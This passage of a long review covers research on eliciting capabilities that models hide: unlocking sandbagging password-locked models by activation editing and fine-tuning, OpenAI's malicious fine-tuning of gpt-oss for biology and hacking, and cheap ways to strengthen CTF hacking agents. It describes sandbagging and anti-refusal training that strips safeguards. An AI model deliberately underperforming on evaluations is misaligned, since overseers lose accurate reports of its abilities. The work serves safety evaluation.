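How an evaluator should interpret a rise like Oak's depends on what she wants to find out. If she wants to know how well the model could hack if someone fine-tuned it, all 35 points count. If she wants to know whether it was sandbagging, she has to subtract what a model that wasn't sandbagging would have gained from the same training, and there is no standard figure for that. Subtracting 10 points, for example, would leave 25, so she would correctly conclude that Oak was sandbagging but estimate that it hid almost twice as much as it did. Taylor and colleagues conclude that removing underperformance may be easier than detecting it, and recommend that developers investigate training on the test task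 itself for dangerous capability evaluations.

### Editing activations instead of weights

As a model processes a prompt, each layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations, that later layers use. Several groups have tried to unlock models by changing the activations without changing the weights. *The Elicitation Game*, a 2025 benchmark by Hofstätter and colleagues, concluded that this does not work on locked models but that fine-tuning does. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (Le, Tan and Williams-King, 2026) challenged that conclusion.

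They ran a locked model on about 40 questions with the password and without it, and recorded the activations each time. The average difference between the two sets gives a direction *v*, which tracks whether the model is holding back. To unlock the model on a new question, they replaced the activations' value along that direction with the value from the honest runs:

$$h \;\mapsto\; h - (h^{\top}v)\,v + t^{*}v$$

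Here *h* is the list of activations at some layer, *hᵀv* is its current value along *v*, and *t*\* is the honest value. An algorithm chose five layers to change.

Le and colleagues tested the method on eleven password-locked models with between 1.5 and 32 billion parameters. On held-out science questions, it recovered 94 to 101% of the gap, compared with 90 to 103% for fine-tuning. In locked models tested on WMDP's biology and hacking questions, it recovered 97 to 102%. A direction computed from grade-school science questions also recovered hidden biology knowledge, so it seems to represent withholding in general rather than a particular subject.

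The earlier attempts may have failed because they moved the value too little. In one model that Le and colleagues examined closely, accuracy stayed flat until the value had moved about 60% of the way from its locked to its honest setting, then rose sharply. *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models* (2024) found that adding random noise to the weights often improves sandbagging models, but on these eleven models it recovered at most 3%. Taylor and colleagues likewise found that noise had a much weaker effect on models trained to sandbag than on models prompted to underperform.

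The percentages are not a like-for-like comparison with fine-tuning, because Le and colleagues used the password to find the honest value, and an evaluator with an unfamiliar model would not have it. Fine-tuning needs correct answers, which an expert can write, while their method needs examples of the model behaving honestly. When they built the reference without the password, recovery fell to about 28%. A direction taken from a model prompted to underperform also recovered almost nothing in one fine-tuned to underperform, so an evaluator would need honest examples from a model whose abilities were hidden in the same way.

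Most of the evidence comes from multiple-choice questions. On code-writing tasks, the method recovered 92 to 105% in three models that specialize in programming, but only 39% in a general-purpose model, whose normal performance it also damaged.

Le and colleagues' edit failed on circuit-broken models, which are given extra training that pushes their internal activations away from their usual values whenever the password is missing. On a circuit-broken model that they built, the edit made performance slightly worse, and fine-tuning recovered no more than 19%. On one from the earlier benchmark, the edit seemed to recover 89%, judging by which answer letter the model favored. When the model had to write freely, much of its text was incoherent, and the genuine recovery was 35%.

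*A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms* (Tan, Le and Williams-King, 2026) offers an explanation. In an ordinary lock, early layers encode a signal to hold back, and a later layer uses that signal to determine the answer. An edit works if it comes after the signal is last written and before the answer is determined. Editing a single layer restored the ability in 28 of 33 runs, with a median recovery of 96%. In a circuit-broken model, many layers rewrite the activations in turn, so no single edit is enough. The researchers did unlock these models by inserting activations copied from runs with the password, but this again requires a prompt that unlocks the model.

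Activation editing is therefore an alternative to fine-tuning that takes few resources when the evaluator already has examples of honest behavior. Le and colleagues say that it performs as well as fine-tuning, but no better. It also needs access to the model's internals, which an ordinary fine-tuning interface does not provide.

### A test in which prompting beat fine-tuning

Fine-tuning did worse in another comparison. In *Eliciting Sandbagged LLM Capability via Structural Interventions on Attention-Head Functional Networks*, Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026) examined attention heads, the components that let a model relate one part of a text to another. They mapped which heads tend to be active together when a model answers honestly and when it sandbags, and found that groups of heads become less closely connected during sandbagging. They then switched off the heads that had lost the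 most connections. In a further version, they trained a small number of adjustments to those heads, using as many correct examples as they used for fine-tuning.

They first tested models that a prompt had told to underperform. On MMLU, their trained version took Mistral-24B to 71%, compared with 68% for full fine-tuning, and its results varied much less between runs. The effect of prompting depended heavily on the model. Putting five solved examples in the prompt brought Qwen3-32B to 73%, compared with 64% for full fine-tuning, but lowered Mistral-24B's score from 24% to 16%.

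The researchers also tested four Mistral models from the Hofstätter benchmark, two with a password lock and two with both a password lock and circuit breaking. "Base" models have had only general training on text, while "instruct" models have also been trained to follow instructions. Prefilling means writing the first words of the model's answer for it.

| Accuracy in Niyigaba and colleagues | Password-locked, base | Password-locked, instruct | Circuit-broken, base | Circuit-broken, instruct |
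|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five examples in the prompt | 58% | 51% | 27% | 28% |
| Prefilled answer | 57% | 50% | 61% | 25% |
| Fine-tuning, all weights | 28% | 18% | 58% | 29% |
| Fine-tuning, LoRA | 39% | 21% | 55% | 34% |
| Trained adjustments to selected heads | 52% | 52% | 57% | 39% |

On the two password-locked models, five examples in the prompt beat the better kind of fine-tuning by 19 and 30 points. The fine-tuning here was probably weak, which may explain the apparent conflict with Greenblatt and colleagues. Niyigaba and colleagues describe supervised fine-tuning as a method that uses a small number of demonstrations, and one of their comparisons used sixteen. Greenblatt and colleagues needed a few hundred for multiple-choice questions. The results also varied widely, with a standard deviation of 17 points across five runs of full fine-tuning on the password-locked base model. An evaluator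 who fine-tunes once on a handful of multiple-choice answers could easily conclude that a model has few hidden abilities.

The other half of the explanation is that a prompt could open these locks. The person who builds a lock partly controls whether that is possible, so fine-tuning's lead over prompting in such experiments, or the lack of one, depends a good deal on how the lock was made. For MMLU, Greenblatt and colleagues trained their model to keep answering badly even when the prompt contained a correctly solved example. They put no special effort into making their locks resist other prompts, and they say that their models are a poor fit for judging prompting methods.

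### What artificial locks can show about real models

Failures on locked models are informative because the ability is known to be there. Cedar shows that a team can spend 160 hours on prompts and transcripts and still miss a model that is underperforming on most of its tests. Oak shows that neither anti-refusal training nor training on other subjects is sure to bring out a narrowly hidden ability. A method that misses a known ability in these models gives little assurance about models that are less well understood.

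Success is weaker evidence, because artificial locks may be unusually easy to break. Researchers add most of them by briefly fine-tuning a finished model. Greenblatt and colleagues also tested very small models that were locked from the start of training. Unlocking these took two to four times as much data, though the total was still small. The forum post *An empirical study of methods for SFTing opaque reasoning* reports difficulty in training models to sandbag in a way that withstood even weak training methods. In the same study, training did restore models that a prompt had told to sandbag, but apparently only because it made them worse at following any instructions in the prompt.

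Greenblatt and colleagues also trained their models to be particularly good at the task before hiding that ability, which probably made it easier to recover. An ability that a real model learned incidentally may not return after one example.

A model that sandbagged for its own reasons could be easier or harder to counter than a password-locked one. Taylor and colleagues point out that it might have to reason about when to underperform, and that evaluators could notice this in its written reasoning. It might also adapt to their methods, which a password lock can't do. Redwood Research's *Misalignment and Strategic Underperformance* expresses high uncertainty about how hard sandbagging will be to prevent. It predicts that training will remove sandbagging easily in some domains and offers little hope for others.

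The recovery percentages also don't measure how large the elicitation gap is in an ordinary model, because whoever builds the lock decides how much ability to hide. In the eleven models of Le and colleagues, the gap was between 77 and 98 points. A gap of 98 points means that the locked model got almost every question wrong, whereas guessing among four options would have scored about 25%. An evaluator would notice that without fine-tuning the model. Recovering 100% of such a gap adds 98 points, while recovering 100% of the gap from Oak's lock would have added 13. To find out how many points fine-tuning adds on a biology or hacking test, researchers have to fine-tune models that nobody has locked.

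## OpenAI's worst-case fine-tuning of gpt-oss in biology and hacking

In 2025, before releasing gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI tested how dangerous an attacker could make the model, because its weights are open and anyone can download them and train it further. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe fine-tuning the model to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, which they call malicious fine-tuning. Some biology scores rose a lot, but most of the gain came from ending refusals and from web browsing. Training on biology itself added very little. In hacking, fine-tuning made no clearly measurable difference.

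### The attacker OpenAI simulated

OpenAI imagined an attacker who is good at training models, can collect specialist data, and has a seven-figure budget in US dollars for computing. Such an attacker couldn't build a model like gpt-oss from scratch but could train an existing one much further. To simulate the attack, OpenAI used the reinforcement learning software it uses to train its own reasoning models, software that few real attackers could match.

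The attacker's seven-figure budget is generous, comparable to the cost of the computing used to train gpt-oss-120b in the first place. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), that training took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chips, or $4.2 million at an assumed price of $2 an hour. The budget describes what the attacker could spend, and OpenAI left estimates of what such fine-tuning would actually cost for later work.

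This attacker isn't the worst case in every respect. METR (2025), which reviewed the method for OpenAI, notes that the threat model left out actors with more resources. For example, a biology start-up might retrain the model heavily for its own research and publish the new weights, which an attacker could then use as a starting point.

Wallace and colleagues did not expect further training to change gpt-oss dramatically, only to improve it in specific areas, because OpenAI had already trained it extensively with reinforcement learning on a broad range of tasks. A model with less prior training might gain more.

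### What each ingredient added in biology

In biology, the researchers compared versions of the model, adding one kind of training at a time. They first added anti-refusal training, which uses reinforcement learning to reward the model for complying with unsafe requests. This brought refusals close to zero without harming scores on general benchmarks such as GPQA, a set of hard science questions. Next, they trained the model to browse the web better than the released version could, because earlier OpenAI work had found that browsing substantially raises biology scores. Last, they added task-specific fine-tuning on biology material from public and internal sources, with extra data for the model's weakest skill, finding mistakes in laboratory protocols.

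OpenAI used four tests of its own:

- Tacit Knowledge has multiple-choice questions about know-how that people usually pick up from colleagues or from experience.
- Gryphon Free Response asks for long written answers about the stages of making a biological threat.
- ProtocolQA asks the model to find and fix errors in published laboratory protocols.
- TroubleshootingBench does the same with unpublished protocols that scientists have used themselves.

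SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, ran four more tests with OpenAI. The tests cover virology troubleshooting, work with human pathogens, methods in molecular biology, and "world-class" biology that few experts know.

The scores in the table come from Papernotes' machine-made summary of *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, so they are best treated as approximate. The last column gives scores for a helpful-only version of OpenAI's closed model o3, with browsing.

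| Test (score in %) | Released | Anti-refusal | Plus browsing | Plus biology training | Added by biology training | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tacit Knowledge | 68.0 | 67.0 | 75.4 | 75.7 | +0.3 | 76.9 |
| Gryphon Free Response | 0.0 | 62.5 | 66.9 | 71.5 | +4.6 | 72.0 |
| ProtocolQA | 26.5 | 22.5 | 25.6 | 28.2 | +2.6 | 39.2 |
| TroubleshootingBench | 23.0 | 23.7 | 24.6 | 25.7 | +1.1 | 32.2 |
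| SecureBio: virology | – | 42.2 | 38.2 | 36.4 | −1.8 | – |
| SecureBio: human pathogens | – | 48.7 | 54.2 | 53.6 | −0.6 | 49.0 |
| SecureBio: molecular biology | – | 47.9 | 48.5 | 48.8 | +0.3 | 47.5 |
| SecureBio: world-class biology | – | 42.0 | 49.6 | 47.9 | −1.7 | 54.8 |

The reported gap between o3 and the fully trained model on Tacit Knowledge is doubtful, because Papernotes puts o3 about a point ahead and the paper's text puts it a point behind.

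The step from browsing to biology training best isolates the effect of task-specific fine-tuning, because the models before and after it both comply with requests and can browse. This step added an average of 0.6 percentage points across the eight tests, raising scores on OpenAI's own tests by about 2 points and lowering those on SecureBio's by about 1. OpenAI built two of its four tests with the consultancy Gryphon Scientific, which also helped make some of the training data. The small gains on OpenAI's tests could therefore partly reflect familiarity with the questions' style, the effect that Wang and Heckel found in mathematics.

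These gains could also be chance. A gain of 1.1 points is about half a question on TroubleshootingBench, which has 52 questions, and a gain of 2.6 points is about three questions on ProtocolQA, which has 108. Wallace and colleagues plotted 95% confidence intervals for their biology results and describe some intervals in the study as several points wide. If each question counts as a single right-or-wrong trial, the interval around one score would be about 12 points either way on TroubleshootingBench and 8 on ProtocolQA. The difference between two versions is more certain than that because both answered the same questions, but changes of one to three points on tests this small are still weak evidence of a real difference.

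Browsing added more, 3.3 points on average. It helped most on Tacit Knowledge and world-class biology, where looking up an obscure fact is useful, but the virology score fell by 4. Some of the average gain is due to scaffolding, since a browser is a tool, and the scores don't separate the effect of having the browser from the effect of training the model to use it.

Wallace and colleagues also report no biology results for prompts that include solved examples or are otherwise carefully designed. They did try consensus, which takes the most common answer from many independent copies of the model, but it didn't improve the score on Tacit Knowledge, the only biology test for which they show the result. Consensus can correct occasional mistakes, but not ones that most copies make. The results therefore show how little the biology training added to a browsing model that already complied, but not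 whether a good prompt could have added as much.

### The rise from zero on Gryphon Free Response

In the table, the score on Gryphon Free Response rises from 0 to 71.5. The released model scored 0 because it refused to answer. Anti-refusal training alone raised the score to 62.5, which is 87% of the total gain, and browsing and biology training then added less than 5 points each.

The released model must already have had most of the knowledge needed to score 62.5. Anti-refusal training rewards compliance and isn't designed to teach biology, and it barely changed the scores on Tacit Knowledge and TroubleshootingBench. On ProtocolQA, where the released model did not refuse, the score fell by 4 points. If the training had taught much biology, some of these other scores should have risen too.

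The version with only anti-refusal training already scored three times as high as human experts, who score about 20% on this test. Anyone with a good helpful-only model would have seen this without training on biology. An evaluator who knew only the first and last scores might instead conclude that fine-tuning had turned a harmless model into one well above the experts.

Prompting might have been enough to get past gpt-oss's refusals. Wallace and colleagues did not fine-tune the other open-weight models in their comparison, but used special prompts and repeated sampling to get answers when those models refused. On Gryphon Free Response, DeepSeek R1-0528 scored 74.4, Kimi K2 66.6 and Qwen3 Thinking 76.8, all without browsing. Two of the three scored higher than the fully trained gpt-oss. These are different models with different safety training, so their scores don't prove that prompting would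 have worked as well on gpt-oss.

The paper's explanation of the biology gains matches the table. It attributes them partly to the model no longer refusing and partly to greater ability in biology, and later states that most of the improvement came from anti-refusal training and the browsing tool.

### The tests that mattered most for the safety rating

Gryphon Free Response did little to show whether gpt-oss had reached OpenAI's "High" level, because an earlier model, o3, had already passed the expert score on similar tests without getting that rating. METR explains that o3 was close to the High threshold and had beaten the experts on three of four biology tests, with ProtocolQA the exception. METR therefore thought ProtocolQA could be especially important in deciding whether a model counted as High, and made several recommendations about it.

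Fine-tuning raised gpt-oss's ProtocolQA score from 26.5 for the released model to 28.2 for the fully trained one, against an expert baseline of 54. The biology training closed about 19% of the gap between the browsing version and o3. On TroubleshootingBench, it closed about 14% of the corresponding gap, and the fully trained model scored almost 11 points below the expert baseline of 36.4.

The gains on the skills that the extra data targeted may have been small because the model was already near its limit. In that case, a developer could have skipped the biology training and reached the same rating. Or the training may have been too weak to teach these skills, and a better-prepared attacker could go further. The scores fit both explanations. The second matters for an open-weight model because gains from training are part of its risk.

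Before release, OpenAI had filtered hazardous biology out of the original training data and cut several biology-related datasets by about half. To estimate what an attacker could gain by putting this material back, Wallace and colleagues gave the same anti-refusal training to o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose data had not been cut in the same way. The two models did about equally well in biology. The researchers suggest that the cuts had made little difference to gpt-oss's performance, so an attacker might not gain much quickly by training it on more biology texts.

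This evidence is indirect because the models could differ in other ways and nobody ran the extra training. The paper also notes as a limitation that restoring the removed documents could bring gains beyond those from reinforcement learning. Many harmful abilities depend on combining knowledge, and a model can't be rewarded for using facts it never learned.

### Hacking practice that barely moved the score

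For hacking, the researchers trained a separate version of gpt-oss by reinforcement learning on 264 capture-the-flag challenges from high-school competitions, college competitions, and a set with no assigned difficulty. The model could use a terminal with standard security tools, as well as a web browser that blocked pages with solutions. The researchers used the public benchmark Cybench to decide when to stop training, and kept professional-level challenges for the final test.

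The score on those professional challenges rose slightly but stayed within the original model's confidence interval. According to OpenAI's model card, the fine-tuned model scored 3 percentage points below o3.

The paper's intervals probably understate the uncertainty. Wallace and colleagues label them as 95% intervals, but according to a footnote they run from the 5th to the 95th percentile, which covers 90%. The calculation also resampled the model's attempts at each challenge while keeping the set of challenges fixed, so the intervals leave out the uncertainty from which challenges happened to be in the test. Fine-tuning may have produced a modest real gain or no gain.

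The choice of measure could also have hidden some improvement. OpenAI ran 16 attempts per challenge and reported pass@12, which hardly changes when a model becomes more reliable on challenges it could already solve half the time. The result is therefore good evidence that training did not enable the model to solve many new challenges, but weaker evidence that it did not make the model more reliable.

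OpenAI also tested the model in five cyber ranges, which are imitation networks where an attacker has to chain several steps together. Four were easy by OpenAI's standards and one was medium. Every model, including o3, scored 0% without hints. The paper implies that some attempts succeeded with hints, but the model card reports that no model solved any scenario even with them. A test on which every model scores zero can't show a small gain, because a model that gets one step further than before still scores zero.

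### Other ways of raising the hacking score

The researchers then tried several alternatives to reinforcement learning. Fine-tuning gpt-oss on successful solutions from an internal model that preceded o3 did not help, even when gpt-oss first reworded the solutions in its own style. They also built a scaffold that used internal best-of-k sampling, in which the model proposes several next commands at each step and picks the best one, but this brought only minor gains. Wallace and colleagues report that none of the methods they tried added more than 4 percentage points.

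The demonstrations failed with gpt-oss, whereas training the locked model Oak on a single transcript raised its hacking score by far more than its lock had hidden. Part of the extra gain may have come from Oak learning to use tools, which OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss extensively to do. Good demonstrations would also have been likely to bring out a large hidden hacking ability in gpt-oss, so their failure makes one less likely but doesn't rule it out.

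Simply trying again can still raise the chance of success, if the attacker can afford enough attempts. To estimate how many it would take, the researchers fitted a curve to the pass@k results:

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^{k^{\alpha}}$$

*p* is the chance of success on one attempt, and *α* adjusts for similarity between attempts. Attempts are independent when *α* is 1, but at 0.5, 100 attempts are worth only 10 independent ones because the model repeats its mistakes. Wallace and colleagues estimated from their fit that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts to reach 75% on the professional challenges. The four-point limit evidently doesn't cover retries on this scale.

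Such an estimate depends heavily on the shape of the curve, which is based on the assumption that all the challenges are equally hard. If the model can't solve some of them at all, more attempts won't help. The researchers think that hundreds of attempts could be practical for a well-funded attacker working offline, for example one searching public code for flaws. On somebody else's live system, that many failures would probably attract attention.

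### Why fine-tuning helped in biology and hardly at all in hacking

Wallace and colleagues explain the difference by noting that the two main causes of the biology gains, anti-refusal training and browsing, were of little use in hacking. The original gpt-oss never refused in the hacking tests, so there were no refusals for training to remove. Even after training, the model did not try to browse in 74% of cases, and browsing turned up information that helped it make progress in only 4%, according to an automated classifier.

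Most of the remaining failures came from weak general agent skills rather than from anything specific to hacking. The model wasted time on slow commands, misunderstood time limits, made formatting errors in tool calls, and gave up too early on promising approaches. It also made too little use of the hints in the cyber ranges. The researchers were not surprised that training on 264 hacking exercises failed to correct these problems, since OpenAI had already trained the model extensively on agent tasks.

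This explanation is plausible, but the same list of failures suggests that OpenAI had not reached the model's limit. Formatting errors and misread time limits resemble what METR, in its guidelines, calls spurious failures, which a small change to the scaffold can often fix. Warning the model before a command timed out might have raised the score without any training. The researchers acknowledge that their scaffolds were basic, and that other groups have improved results by having one agent track the plan and delegate parts of it to others. The hacking result is therefore evidence only that this fine-tuning added little to a simple scaffold. How much a better scaffold would have added, alone or with fine-tuning, is unknown.

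### How hard OpenAI tried, and who checked

Wallace and colleagues also call the training data relatively small and incomplete. The hacking set, for example, had 264 competition problems and was strong in cryptography, but it contained no previously unknown flaws in real software. The model might have learned more from more varied exercises.

A developer that tests its own model before a planned release also has an interest in finding only small gains. It chooses the training data and decides when to stop, and outsiders can't easily tell whether a small gain reflects the model's limits or a weak attempt at fine-tuning. OpenAI addressed this concern partly by inviting METR, SecureBio and the computer scientist Daniel Kang to review the method. They received a draft of the paper and private details of the training data, and had an hour to question the researchers. According to OpenAI, the reviewers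 made 22 recommendations and the company acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 the reviewers had marked highly urgent.

Some of these changes made the test stronger. METR had asked for training data closer to ProtocolQA, and OpenAI added some. Reviewers also prompted OpenAI to fix an older version of ProtocolQA that had overstated the models' performance, and to separate refusals from failures of ability. Without that separation, the rise on Gryphon Free Response would be much harder to interpret. OpenAI did not adopt an urgent recommendation to use a stronger best-of-N scaffold in all its tests. It expected limited gains from this, having tried something similar on part of the hacking tests.

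OpenAI would consider only those recommendations from METR's review that it could carry out within 14 business days, which ruled out collecting a large new dataset. METR did not judge the model's overall abilities or whether OpenAI should publish the weights. It worked under a nondisclosure agreement and had to submit its account of the review to OpenAI for approval. OpenAI made METR remove a reference to differences between the draft and the published paper, though METR says its conclusions did not change.

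METR's main remaining complaint is that OpenAI has not published clear criteria for rating a model High, such as which expert baselines the model would have to beat. When METR asked for them, OpenAI replied that it had registered internal thresholds in advance for biology and chemistry, but it did not share them or the reasons behind them. After training, gpt-oss scored 28.2 on ProtocolQA, but outsiders can't check how much higher it would have had to score for OpenAI to hold it back.

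OpenAI did not release the fine-tuned versions, which is sensible given their purpose but makes the exact results hard to reproduce. The weights of gpt-oss are public, so another group with enough skill and money could try the same kind of fine-tuning, which is a stronger check than is possible with most closed models.

### How the results entered the release decision

OpenAI published gpt-oss on August 5, 2025. According to its model card, the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the fine-tuning tests and concluded that the model had not reached the High level in biology and chemistry or in hacking, even after training with OpenAI's best methods. Wallace and colleagues describe the rating as a judgment that considers threat models and safeguards as well as test scores.

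OpenAI also asked whether releasing gpt-oss would give attackers much that they couldn't already get from other open-weight models. On Tacit Knowledge, Kimi K2 came within about a point of the fully trained gpt-oss, and on Gryphon Free Response two other models scored higher. OpenAI's model did better on ProtocolQA and clearly led on TroubleshootingBench, where Papernotes lists 25.7 against 18.4 for the best competitor. OpenAI concluded that the release would not significantly advance the most dangerous biology abilities available in open models.

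OpenAI fine-tuned only its own model, and most of the competing models had no browser, so the comparison probably made gpt-oss look more dangerous relative to them than it was. This error is on the cautious side for a decision about added risk, but it isn't reassuring about total risk. The researchers warn that a series of releases, each only slightly better than the last, could eventually carry open models past a dangerous threshold.

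On SecureBio's automated tests, Wallace and colleagues report that the fine-tuned versions did about as well as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points better than a version of DeepSeek R1 with browsing. The listed scores show that lead over DeepSeek only when virology is left out. The fully trained model is about 4 points ahead on average across the other three tests, but only 1 point ahead across all four. SecureBio also used longer design problems, tasks for agents and manual testing. OpenAI says that across all the tests, the fine-tuned gpt-oss generally did better than an unmodified DeepSeek R1 but was less reliable than o3 and went into less depth.

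### Larger and newer models

Removing refusals has a large effect on other open models too. In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues removed the safeguards from Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models with between 0.5 and 405 billion parameters. They compared the dangerous abilities of the protected and modified versions in biology, chemistry and hacking, and found that the gap grew with model size, since larger models generally contain more knowledge for refusals to withhold. But the study measures the effect of removing safeguards, and doesn't show that larger models gain more from task-specific fine-tuning.

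Training on 264 exercises barely helped gpt-oss, but newer models' scores weaken any inference that capture-the-flag performance was close to a general ceiling. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) reports that scores rose from 27% for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 76% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max that November, about three months after the gpt-oss study. The two scores don't isolate the effect of fine-tuning, because the models may differ in many other respects.

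In biology, the human baselines OpenAI used are becoming less useful. When SecureBio tested two early versions of GPT-5.5 in April 2026, with OpenAI's filter for biological content switched off, the model exceeded all the expert scores on SecureBio's question-based tests. Even before fine-tuning, such a model would exceed a threshold set at the expert score.

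## Hacking agents: fine-tuning against more attempts and better prompts

An attacker with a hacking agent and a small budget can spend the money on fine-tuning, more attempts or better prompts. OpenAI saw little benefit from fine-tuning gpt-oss for hacking, but it did not compare the methods at equal cost. In *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) compared five methods under the same small budget. Fine-tuning the agent on its own successes achieved much less than letting it try again. Other teams have had larger gains from fine-tuning on stronger models' solutions, but this training probably teaches a good deal of new hacking skill as well as revealing skill the model already had.

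### Five methods on one budget

Wei and colleagues, most of them at Princeton University, used Qwen2.5-Coder 32B, an open-weight model that is strong at programming. They ran it in an existing scaffold for capture-the-flag exercises, after removing a tool that let the agent give up. Their main test was InterCode CTF, a set of 100 exercises from a competition for high-school students. They dropped 10 that could no longer be solved, for example because a server had gone offline, and split the rest into 54 for development and 36 for testing, with a similar mix of difficulty in each group. The baseline agent solved 58% of the test exercises on average in a single attempt of up to 20 rounds, each consisting of one command and its result.

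The budget was eight GPU-hours, the equivalent of running one Nvidia H100 chip for eight hours, which costs less than $36. The attacker had no outside help, such as a stronger model or human solutions. Wei and colleagues excluded it because it would blur how much of the danger came from the model itself. That left five methods:

- **Retries.** The agent starts each exercise again from scratch. The budget covers up to 33 attempts.
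- **More rounds.** The agent gets more steps within one attempt. Gains stopped at 40 rounds, which cost about 2.5 GPU-hours.
- **Prompt rewriting.** After each failure, the model reads the transcript and adds advice to its own next prompt. The budget covers up to 15 attempts.
- **Self-training.** The model attempts the development exercises once, and the attacker fine-tunes it on the 33 transcripts in which it succeeded. This costs 7.1 GPU-hours, including the test.
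- **Workflow rewriting.** The model redesigns the part of its scaffold that controls how it plans and uses tools, and the attacker keeps the version that does best on the development exercises. Each revision costs about 2 GPU-hours.

Only self-training changes the weights. An appendix gives the average number of the 36 test exercises that the agent still failed under each method. The last column converts the change into percentage points.

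| Method | Attempts | Failed before | Failed after | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 rounds instead of 20 | 1 | 16.2 | 15.1 | +3 |
| Self-training, 5 passes over the data | 1 | 16.2 | 16.8 | −2 |
| Self-training, 10 passes | 1 | 16.2 | 16.6 | −1 |
| Workflow rewriting, 2 revisions | 1 | 16.2 | 13.2 | +8 |
| Retries | 10 | 15.1 | 7.0 | +22 |
| Prompt rewriting | 10 | 16.2 | 6.7 | +26 |

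The starting number of failures is slightly lower for retries because Wei and colleagues calculated it by resampling their runs. It corresponds to the 58% baseline, while 16.2 failures correspond to 55%. One exercise is worth 2.8 percentage points, so the small differences in the table could easily be due to chance.

The row for 5 passes conflicts with the paper's main text, where Wei and colleagues report that this version of the model beat the original on the test exercises at every number of attempts. They call this result surprising, given how few examples they used. They don't explain why the appendix shows slightly more failures. If self-training did help, its effect on a single attempt was probably small.

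### What "more than 40%" refers to

The paper's main finding is that the attacker can improve the agent "by more than 40% relative to the baseline". Forty percent of the 58% baseline is about 23 percentage points, which brings the agent to 81%, the level prompt rewriting had reached after ten attempts. A gain of 40 percentage points would have taken the agent to 98%, or less than one failure in 36 exercises.

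In *The “Bubble” of Risk*, a blog post about the study, Wei writes that an attacker could improve the agent's success rate "by over 40%", which a reader could easily mistake for percentage points. The figure is also for the best of the five methods, so it doesn't measure what fine-tuning adds.

### Why prompt rewriting came out ahead

Prompt rewriting gives the agent information about the exercise it is trying to solve. If one approach has failed, the next prompt can include advice against it. Self-training uses only transcripts from other exercises that the model had just solved without help.

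Most of the gain, though, comes from having more attempts. Ten plain retries added 22 points, and ten attempts with rewritten prompts added 26. From the second attempt on, the number of unsolved exercises always differed by less than one between the two methods. Wei and colleagues point out that rewriting almost eliminated failures caused by badly formatted commands, cutting them from 2.9 exercises to 0.2. But plain retries cut them from 2.4 to 0.1, so this improvement doesn't show that rewriting the prompts helped. An agent that makes formatting errors at random will eventually complete an attempt without one.

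Wei and colleagues rank prompt rewriting first at the full budget. Its lead over plain retries looks fragile, because the same money buys about twice as many retries as rewrites, and after ten retries, each new one was still cutting the number of failures by about a third of an exercise. Both methods are much more clearly ahead of self-training, which uses most of the budget before the attack begins. The researchers estimate that the rest pays for at most three attempts.

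This was a weak form of fine-tuning. The training set held 33 transcripts, and the attacker collected successes and trained on them only once. Wei and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning could do better. In their experiment, a very small budget was better spent on more attempts than on this kind of training, but that might not hold for a larger budget.

### How longer training can reduce pass@k

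The model trained for 10 passes did better than the model trained for 5 passes when each had a single attempt at the development exercises, which included the training examples. When each had many attempts per exercise, the 10-pass model did worse on both the development and test sets.

Retries only help if the attempts differ. Fine-tuning on successful transcripts makes the model more likely to repeat what worked in them, and so less likely to try anything else. Suppose a model has a 20% chance per attempt of finding the right approach to each of two exercises. Its pass@1 is 20%, and with ten independent attempts its pass@10 is 89%. After training, it uses the same approach every time, which always solves the first exercise and never solves the second. Training has therefore raised its pass@1 from 20% to 50% but lowered its pass@10 from 89% to 50%.

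The appendix contains some evidence of this. The number of exercises that the agent failed because it kept issuing the same command rose from 0.9 to 1.8 after 10 passes. An evaluator who reports only pass@1 after fine-tuning could therefore conclude that a model has become more dangerous, even though an attacker with many attempts would do better with the original. Reporting pass@1 and pass@k for both versions would avoid this mistake.

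### When the attacker has only one attempt

Some targets don't allow repeated attacks. A login page may lock an account after a few wrong passwords, whereas people who have copied a program to their own computer can attack it as often as they like. Wei and colleagues call the first kind of environment stateful, because earlier actions have lasting effects, and measure success there by pass@1.

An attacker with only one attempt can't retry, and can't use prompt rewriting because it relies on learning from a failure on the same target. The attacker can still allow more rounds, fine-tune the model in advance or improve the workflow. Improving the workflow helps most, with a gain of 8 points in the appendix's figures. Fine-tuning ranks higher here only because retries and prompt rewriting, which produce larger gains, are excluded.

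More rounds also help little. On Cybench, a set of 40 professional-level exercises, tripling the number of rounds from 10 to 30 reduced the average number of failures only from 38.0 to 37.5. The agent often repeated one command until it ran out of rounds. In one example, it started repeating itself at round 5 and continued to round 60.

An attacker pays for fine-tuning once and can then use the model on any number of targets, but has to pay for retries on each target separately. This comparison mostly hides that advantage because Wei and colleagues charge the whole cost of training to a test of 36 exercises. In an attack on thousands of systems, the training would cost almost nothing per system, though it would still have to improve the model.

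### Training on a stronger model's solutions

Two 2025 papers from researchers at Amazon Web Services report much larger gains from fine-tuning. Both allow the outside help that Wei and colleagues excluded.

*Cyber-Zero* (Zhuo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned open-weight models on 9,464 transcripts that a stronger model, DeepSeek-V3, had generated from published solutions to old CTF exercises. DeepSeek-V3 also simulated the computer's responses, so no real system was involved. The follow-up, *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo* (Zhuo, Wang and colleagues, 2025), had DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-Coder attack working copies of 658 exercises and kept 486 transcripts of successful attacks, from 274 of the exercises.

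Both studies tested the models before and after training in the same scaffold, EnIGMA+. It gives the agent a terminal, security tools and up to 40 turns. Both used 91 exercises from InterCode CTF, 192 university-level exercises from NYU CTF Bench, and the 40 from Cybench. The table gives pass@1 before and after training for the Qwen3 models, with the gain in percentage points in brackets. The last column combines all 323 exercises.

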